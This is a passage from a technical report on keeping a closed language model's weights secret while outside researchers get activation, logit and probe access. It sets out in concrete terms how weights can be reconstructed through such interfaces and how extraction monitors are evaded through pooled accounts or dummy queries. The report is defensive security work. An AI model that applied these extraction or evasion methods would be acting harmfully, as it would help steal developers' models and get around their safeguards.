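The logit attack and both key-matrix attacks need at least 8,192 tokens, so the budget runs out before any of them can finish. The budget doesn't prevent smaller leaks, though. A caller who can switch on one neuron at a time gets a row of the down matrix from each answer, and even with a multiplier of 100, the budget is enough to get 619 of the 28,672 rows.

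Others have weighted queries by how much they reveal. *QUEEN* (2024) adds up the sensitivity of a caller's queries over time. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes an earlier system that estimated how much of a model a caller had already learned. That system approximated the model with a decision tree, which doesn't work for complex models and isn't needed when the budget counts returned numbers.

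Everyone who might cooperate has to share one budget, which would give each of fifty researchers about 1,240 stream vectors. The budget also has to last as long as the weights stay in use, because old readings remain valid. A limit that resets every hour or month can't replace a lifetime total. Under RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour, the whole 1.01 GB could leak in 106 days. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model should share one budget.

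### How many activations researchers use

Interpretability studies often need far more than this. A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property of the text from an activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted linear regressions, which need data similar to what linear probes need.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the amount of data needed to train one varies widely. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained autoencoders on a narrow set of spatial reasoning tasks, while *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a quick-check setting for its own. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained on general text with a 9-billion-weight model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) produced more than 400 autoencoders and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations. Testing finished autoencoders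 also takes many readings, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

| Study | Activation vectors | Size at the reference model's width | Multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Massive Activations*, testing | Up to 150,000 | 2.5 GB | 2.4 |
| *Dark Matter*, linear regressions | 247,000 | 4.0 GB | 4 |
| *From Human Cognition*, per language | 300,000–420,000 | 4.9–6.9 GB | 5–7 |
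| *DLM-Scope*, quick check | 1 million | 16 GB | 16 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 1 billion | 16 TB | 16,000 |
| *Gemma Scope*, per autoencoder | 4–16 billion | 66–262 TB | 65,000–258,000 |

If the interface exposed the input and output of every matrix, a thief with well-spread inputs would need about 57,000 tokens to recover the weights. A billion-token study uses 17,000 times as many. Training an autoencoder normally requires activations from only one hook point, where the minimum for a thief is much higher, but a billion tokens is still over 200 times the 4.3 million needed for the stream after layer 40. Any budget below that minimum would therefore rule out such a study if the activations leave the server.

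Activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's, needs much less data returned. The server can keep the activation and return one score per run, measuring how much the answer changed. Testing every combination of 80 layers and 20 token positions on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take 1.6 million runs but use only 0.3% of the budget.

### Running the analysis on the developer's machines

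The same approach works for probes and autoencoders: the server collects the activations, runs the analysis and returns only the result. NDIF, the service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, already works partly like this for open models. A version for closed models would have to restrict the results to approved types. A probe for the reference model's stream has 8,192 coefficients, so returning it releases as many numbers as returning one activation, even if the server trained it on a million activations.

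*eDIF* (2025) reports on a European service built on the same software. Participants liked intervening on models without needing large computers of their own. They also experienced intermittent freezes, and some worried that hiding the complexity could make results less transparent and harder to reproduce. Those worries would be greater with a closed model, because researchers couldn't check the developer's calculations against the raw activations.

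Results computed on the server can still leak weights. If a caller asks for a probe that predicts one entry of a key vector from the normalised stream, the best probe is exactly the column of the key matrix that computes that entry. The server has then carried out the least-squares attack for the caller. In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) gave first outputs of 1 and 0. The probe that fits them is (2, −1), the first column of the matrix. For the reference model, 1,024 such probes would return an entire key matrix using 1.7% of the budget. The server should therefore accept only simple labels for the text as probe targets, such as whether a sentence is in French, and never another activation.

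Small or overlapping datasets cause a different leak. A probe trained on a single example can point in the direction of that example's activation. Averages are vulnerable to the same subtraction as summed gradients. If 1,000 tokens have an average activation of m and adding one more changes the average to m′, the added token's activation is 1,001m′ − 1,000m. The server should set a minimum dataset size and refuse requests whose datasets differ by only a few tokens. It should also offer only a fixed set of scores, as with loss functions, and for the same reason.

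A trained dictionary is also a large result. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features. Some are transcoders, which learn to compute a feed-forward block's output from its input. With the same eightfold expansion as the smaller dictionaries, a transcoder for the reference model would have about 1.07 billion numbers, which is twice the budget and more than the 705 million weights in the block it approximates. Returning one for every layer would give the caller an approximate copy of the feed-forward blocks. An ordinary autoencoder is just as large but reveals less about how a layer works, because it only reconstructs its input activation. The developer could keep both kinds on the server and let researchers query which features are active on a given text.

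### Restricting combinations of features

Other restrictions make each returned number less useful to a thief, and each one also rules out some research.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What gets past it | Research it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hook point per project | Solving for a matrix from its two sides | Projects that share readings | Following a computation through several layers |
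| Fixed random projections | Least squares on complete vectors | Learning an approximate, compressed version of a layer | Studying individual neurons |
| Token inputs only | Attacks that use zeros, exact opposites or tiny steps | Least squares on readings, and the logit attack | Steering the model with new vectors |
| Approved datasets | Choosing inputs, and gaining data by adding accounts | Any attack that works on the approved text | Testing new prompts |
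| Logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both | The cheapest logit attacks | Attacks that use the bias alone | Measuring how a bias changes probabilities |
| Cap on biased queries per prompt | Collecting 8,192 logits for one hidden vector | Several accounts, if each has its own cap | Comparing the whole vocabulary on one prompt |

The limit of one hook point has to apply to the whole project. If it applied only to each request, a caller could send the same prompt twice, read the activations on a different side of the matrix each time and combine the results.

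A random projection replaces the 8,192 entries of a stream vector with, say, 256 random mixtures of them. This uses 1/32 as much of the budget and typically changes the distance between two activations by about 4%, so clustering and many probes should still work. Least squares can't recover the full matrix, because most of each input stays hidden. The server has to use the same projection every time. If it drew a new one for each request and told the caller what it was, the caller could recover the full vector by repeating a prompt 32 times.

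Restricting queries to approved datasets is the best defense against callers pooling their access. If everyone sees the same 60,000 tokens through the same hook point, and the server returns identical values each time, a thousand accounts give an attacker no more information than one. The developer could publish those values without exceeding the budget. However, the restriction severely limits safety researchers, who often need to write their own prompts to find out when a model misbehaves.

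Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a caller can add a bias to the logits and also see log-probabilities. They note that in 2023 OpenAI had already stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with another feature. They suggest replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens. Researchers could still exclude words, but they couldn't make the finer adjustments that some use to imitate fine-tuning. The list has to be short, because a caller who also sees log-probabilities could ban the top tokens and read the next ones.

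Carlini and colleagues propose capping biased queries per prompt at a fifth of the model's width, because each query reveals at most five logits. For the reference model, that cap is 1,638 queries. An interface that returns 20 log-probabilities would need a cap of about 409. They also warn that a cap tied to the width would reveal the width, and that enforcing it across accounts means pooling everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks.

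### Many accounts, slow collection and shared results

Per-account query budgets fail against organised groups. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Users of a research interface can likewise share saved activations without sending the developer another query.

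Developers can sometimes link accounts by other means. In February 2026, Anthropic described accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It also described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests to make detection harder.

Detectors look for signs of extraction in the queries. *PRADA* (2018) introduced one for image classifiers. It measures how far each new image is from the nearest earlier image the model put in the same class. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, while attackers who generate images in controlled steps produce spikes in the distribution. The detector raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from a bell curve.

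In the tests, PRADA caught most attacks after 120 to 5,560 queries. It missed one attack on a road-sign classifier because the attack's large steps happened to look normal. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but also caused many false alarms when an honest user sent successive photographs of the same sign. An attacker could evade PRADA by adding three to ten dummy queries for each useful one, or by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

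Later detectors compare groups of text queries with past traffic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested their detector on batches of 1,500 queries. It caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. When attack queries made up 5% of a batch, it caught 59% of such batches. An adapted version of PRADA caught 78% of the pure attack batches, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%.

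Detection depends heavily on how the attacker writes queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two detectors recognised queries built from templates and follow-up questions, but ordinary questions from a fixed pool were largely indistinguishable from honest use.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied extraction campaigns spread over 50 accounts, none of which was unusually active. The best detector looked for accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of real chat traffic not used in its design, it caught campaigns in every week when they used a mathematics dataset, with about 2% false alarms. When ordinary prompts made up half of each account's queries, it still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test.

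Detection fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold. Khilar found no detector that worked at an acceptable false-alarm rate when attackers held 2.5% of accounts or fewer. Ten honest accounts running a standard mathematics benchmark also set off the best detector every time, which is a serious problem for an interface whose users are there to run evaluations.

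In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small imitation model at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign did, because their prompts were less useful for training it. A thief collecting activations wouldn't have this problem, since varied ordinary text works well for least squares. An honest autoencoder study also needs large amounts of varied text, so the queries alone may not distinguish it from theft.

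*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies defences that only monitor the distribution of queries. For models that a small decision tree can compute, it proves that no efficient defence of this kind can both leave honest users alone and reliably stop extraction, given a standard type of cryptographic assumption. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it gives developers no reason to expect a guarantee from monitoring.

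### Vetted users and contracts

Vetting makes the budget easier to enforce, because the developer can count all of an institution's queries against one budget, but it requires reliable identity checks. Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it has tightened verification for security research programmes after distillers exploited them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access by role, which for a research interface could mean giving each project access only to the hook points it needs.

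A contract can cover actions the server can't detect. It can forbid researchers from reconstructing weights or sharing raw readings, require them to delete the readings after the study, and let the developer audit how they were stored. These terms mostly deter institutions with a reputation to lose. They do little against a thief who has stolen a researcher's password, and LLaMA leaked even though Meta approved users individually. The developer should therefore set the total budget assuming that all approved users might pool their readings.

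## Judging a complete interface

Callers can combine everything an interface returns, so a developer has to judge the outputs together. Evaluators already have terms for different combinations of access, but they grade these combinations by how thoroughly they can test a model, not by how much of it they could rebuild.

### Access levels for outside evaluators

Access to a model is usually classed as black-box (prompts and outputs only), grey-box (some internal values as well) or white-box (the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it avoids some risks of deeper access.

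Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule out others. They proposed "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any white-box procedure through an interface but can't copy the parameters. They also noted that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. In their view, sharing a small subset of weights would probably do little harm, while returning products of weights and activations might let a caller rebuild the parameters. They left the design of a safe interface as an open problem.

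Bucknall and Trager had been more cautious in 2023. After reviewing 66 safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers, they proposed giving the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers. They pointed out that researchers can train a probe without seeing the activations, or switch off a component without knowing its original value. One interviewee thought working this way could support useful maps of a model's computation. Another objected that it would still reveal the sizes of the model's components.

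Two papers from January 2026 divided the scale into levels: *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues).

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 (Charnock) | Text, written reasoning, and versions without safety training | At least 20 business days |
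| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, choice of sampling method and fine-tuning | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds reading and changing activations, gradients and logits, and custom losses | More than 20 business days |
| AAL-1 (Brundage) | Text, written reasoning and logits | Weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Months |
| AAL-3 | White-box | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Adds inspection of the weights and checks on the hardware | Continuous |

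Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access can reveal a model's width, and that white-box access might reveal parameters, embedding layers or even weights. The attacks they cite don't fit these levels well. Carlini and colleagues recovered output matrices with only grey-box access, using log-probabilities and a logit bias. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered only the weights of one small private layer. The stronger reason to worry about white-box access (AL3) is that an evaluator who can read and change every activation can solve for the weights. Keeping the parameters on the developer's servers, one of the safeguards Charnock and colleagues suggest, doesn't prevent this.

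Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on controlling where and how auditors work, through monitored devices, rooms on the developer's premises, confidentiality agreements and secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip). An enclave stops people from copying the weights out of memory, but the model's answers still leave the enclave. Brundage and colleagues also allow logits at their lowest level. In a three-week audit of the reference model, RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour would let out 202 MB, which is enough to reveal the model's width but only a tenth of the data needed to recover the output matrix.

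Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risk of model theft as medium for querying a model, high for reading its internals and medium for changing them. They call the ratings indicative. Because "reading internals" covers both activations and weights, reading activations at a single hook point gets the same rating as copying all the weights. The separate ratings also don't show how much easier theft becomes when a caller can both read and change internals.

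Some evaluators now want to work inside the company instead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, argues that employee-like access can be deeper and have stronger security controls. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. For work that needs every hook point, embedding evaluators is better than giving them a remote interface, because the raw readings never have to leave the company.

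### A test for read access in effect

An assessor can turn the earlier definition of read access into three conditions. A caller has read access in effect if one recovery method meets all of them:

- **Quality.** The copy's average loss is at most 0.5 higher than the original's, on text unlike the text used for recovery. A difference of 0.5 means the copy typically gives the correct next token about 61% of the probability the original did.
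- **Cost.** Recovery costs at most a tenth as much as the cheapest other way to get an equally good model. The alternatives include distillation, further training of an open model and training from scratch.
- **Budget.** The answers fit within what all callers together can collect while the weights remain in use.

If q is the copy's extra loss, R(q) the cost of recovery and D(q) the cost of the cheapest alternative, the first two conditions are

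q ≤ 0.5 and R(q) ≤ D(q) / 10.

Both thresholds are judgements. A limit of 0.5 is loose enough to include Brown and colleagues' copy at 1.15 bits per weight, whose loss rose by 0.41 while its exam score barely fell. The cost condition keeps this limit from including too much, because making a poor copy by distillation also takes few resources. R should include any retraining needed to repair the copy.

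For the reference model, solving for every layer's matrices from activations takes fewer than 10¹⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so distilling the model into one of the same size on only a billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 42,000 times as many. An interface that lets a user solve for the matrices this way clearly meets the cost condition.

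The assessor should check the budget first, because a budget too small for even a damaged copy of the weights rules out copying them. With a larger budget, a verdict of "no" relies on there being no known way to extract the weights, so it deserves less confidence.

### Where assessors might draw the line

A stricter assessor would object to any leak of weights. RAND's SL3 rule against reading any copy of the weights supports this view, and Hurel and colleagues warn that access rated as low risk can still enable more serious attacks. The logit attack, for example, makes full answers much cheaper for a distiller to collect. Bucknall and Trager note that even a model's size can become a target that encourages others to build a model as large.

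Partial copies might also help people get around a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then transferred. A copy too poor to replace the original could still be better for developing such attacks than an unrelated open model. However, attackers already have open models, and a single recovered layer can't be run. The benefit is most plausible for a copy of many layers, such as an emulator.

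A more lenient assessor could agree with Casper and colleagues that leaking a few weights matters little, and add that text outputs alone already allow distillation. This view is reasonable for a developer mainly worried about dangerous abilities spreading, but less so for one whose private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, since a small leak could then contain most of what is secret.

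The best compromise is to refuse anything that amounts to read access to the weights and to keep a running list of partial leaks for each model. Leaks that each looked minor may add up to an unacceptable total, for example if callers can recover the output matrix and the developer has also sent four layers to one user and a different set of layers to another.

### Four designs compared

The table applies the test to the reference model. It assumes that callers know the architecture, that scores have 32 bits and other returned numbers have 16 bits, and that the single hook point is after layer 40. A "damaged copy" has 1.15 bits per weight.

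| | Text with top-20 log-probabilities | One hook point, read only, 100 million tokens | All hook points, read and write, 100,000 tokens | Gradients and adapters stay on the server, only scores returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size bound | 1.7 billion tokens for all weights, 120 million for a damaged copy | 1.64 TB returned, 12 times the size of the weights | Up to 1.34 TB returned, 9.5 times the size of the weights | 35 billion scores for all weights, 2.5 billion for a damaged copy |
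| Best published method | Carlini and colleagues' logit attack, which also needs a logit bias | Training a copy on outputs alone, as Sarangi and colleagues did | Recovering layers one at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did with less access | Getting log-probabilities from losses, as Labunets and colleagues did |
| Largest model on which it worked | OpenAI's babbage, output matrix only | An attention stack with 128 weights | A single layer with 1.05 million weights | Google's Gemini, log-probabilities only |
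| Remaining gap | 20 equations for 8,192 unknowns per prompt, and no route to the inner layers | About 276 million times as many weights before the hook | None that matters | 1.05 billion losses for the output matrix, and no method for the rest |
| Read access in effect? | No | No | Yes | No, if the server fixes the list of scores |
| Confidence | High | Moderate | Very high | High |

The size bound doesn't protect the text interface, because a large commercial service can easily return 120 million tokens. The verdict depends instead on there being no known way to recover the inner layers. Adding a logit bias option would expose the output matrix, which is only part of the weights.

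With a single hook after layer 40, the readings depend only on the embedding matrix and the first 40 layers. The later layers affect only the generated text, and 100 million tokens of text carry at most 0.21 GB. Even a damaged copy of those layers and the output matrix would take up about 5 GB, so the caller would have to train a replacement for half the model. The first half is more exposed, because the readings are 23 times the minimum size needed to recover it. Confidence is only moderate because a thief could also train a 40-layer imitation on the readings, and nobody has measured whether this would take far fewer resources than distillation.

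If the hook were after layer 1, a caller would have to work out only that layer and the embedding matrix, but together these are less than 3% of the model. If it were after layer 80, the readings would depend on every layer, and the caller would need at least about 8.5 million tokens. In either position, 100 million tokens is about 1,600 times the lifetime budget calculated in the previous section. A developer who wants protection against attacks not yet invented should therefore keep these readings on the server, even though the verdict is "no".

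Even a much stricter cap of 100,000 tokens gives no protection when callers can read and write at every hook point. A caller can overwrite the input of every matrix in all 80 layers during the same run, switching on one entry at a time to read the stored rows exactly. The down matrices need the most tokens, 28,672, well within the cap.

The embedding matrix is the only part the caller can't read in full. It has one row for each of 128,256 tokens, and the caller can read at most 100,000 rows. The caller would leave out the rarest tokens and miss 0.3% of the model's weights. If the caller read everything the interface returns, the developer would have to stop them after about 75 tokens to keep this design within the earlier budget.

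The last design is safe because each answer is small. The earlier budget would cover about 254 million scores, enough to find the model's width but only a quarter of what is needed to recover the output matrix. This verdict assumes that callers can't define their own scores, submit batches of one example or upload a starting adapter. If they could write their own scoring function, they could make each score contain two weights, and only the cap on the number of scores would protect the model.

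### When to reopen a verdict

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions state the conditions they depend on and lapse when something material changes. Verdicts about leakage should work the same way. Each should name the model version, hook points, numerical precision and total budget, and the assessor should look again if:

- a new attack recovers several layers of a trained model in 16-bit arithmetic without writing activations, which would undermine the verdict on the single hook point
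- someone shows that a copy with far fewer than 1.15 bits per weight still works, which would lower all the size bounds for a damaged copy
- the developer adds a logit bias, a second hook point, custom scores or more precise answers
- an earlier version of the model leaks, or the developer releases a related open model, because callers would then have less left to learn
- investigators find that supposedly separate callers have been sharing readings.

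Changes can also make a verdict less strict. If distillation becomes cheaper, or an open model catches up with the private one, recovering the weights saves a thief less money, so a slow, expensive recovery method might no longer meet the cost condition.

### A trial on an open-weight model

The developer can test a verdict on an open-weight model with the same architecture, where anyone can compare the recovered weights with the true ones. For a private model built like the reference model, Llama 3.1 70B is the obvious choice, with Llama 3.1 8B for cheaper early runs. The trial should use the real interface software, with the same rounding, noise and caps. It could run as follows:

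1. Secretly alter the open model's weights, for example by adding small random changes to a few thousand of them in every layer. The attackers could otherwise submit the public weights as their result. A method that really recovers the weights will reproduce the changes.
2. Give the attack team everything a caller would get, together with the architecture and details of the defences, but no network access to the public weights.
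3. Run the design with all hook points first. The attack should succeed, and if it doesn't, there is something wrong with the trial.
4. For the single hook point, start with one layer before the hook, then try two, four and eight. Record the tokens, returned numbers and computation needed at each depth.
5. Undo the symmetries and measure the error in each matrix. Then run the assembled copy and measure its loss on unfamiliar text.
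6. Distil a model to the same loss using only text, and compare the costs.

Step 4 would provide the most clearly missing evidence. If the resources the attack needs grow a hundredfold each time the number of layers doubles, attacking 40 layers is probably infeasible. If they only double, the conclusion about the single hook point should change. Extrapolating from eight layers to 40 would still be uncertain, so the developer should keep testing deeper models as long as the attack works.

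A failed attack on the open model wouldn't prove that the private model is safe, because the private model's activations might be more varied, which would make its matrices easier to solve for. The developer can check this by comparing the singular values of the two models' activations, and can also run the same attack on the private model under its own security controls.

The open model would also be useful after the trial. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model they can fully inspect, then submit them to run on the real one. Researchers who debug their code on the open model in this way would use less of the private model's budget.
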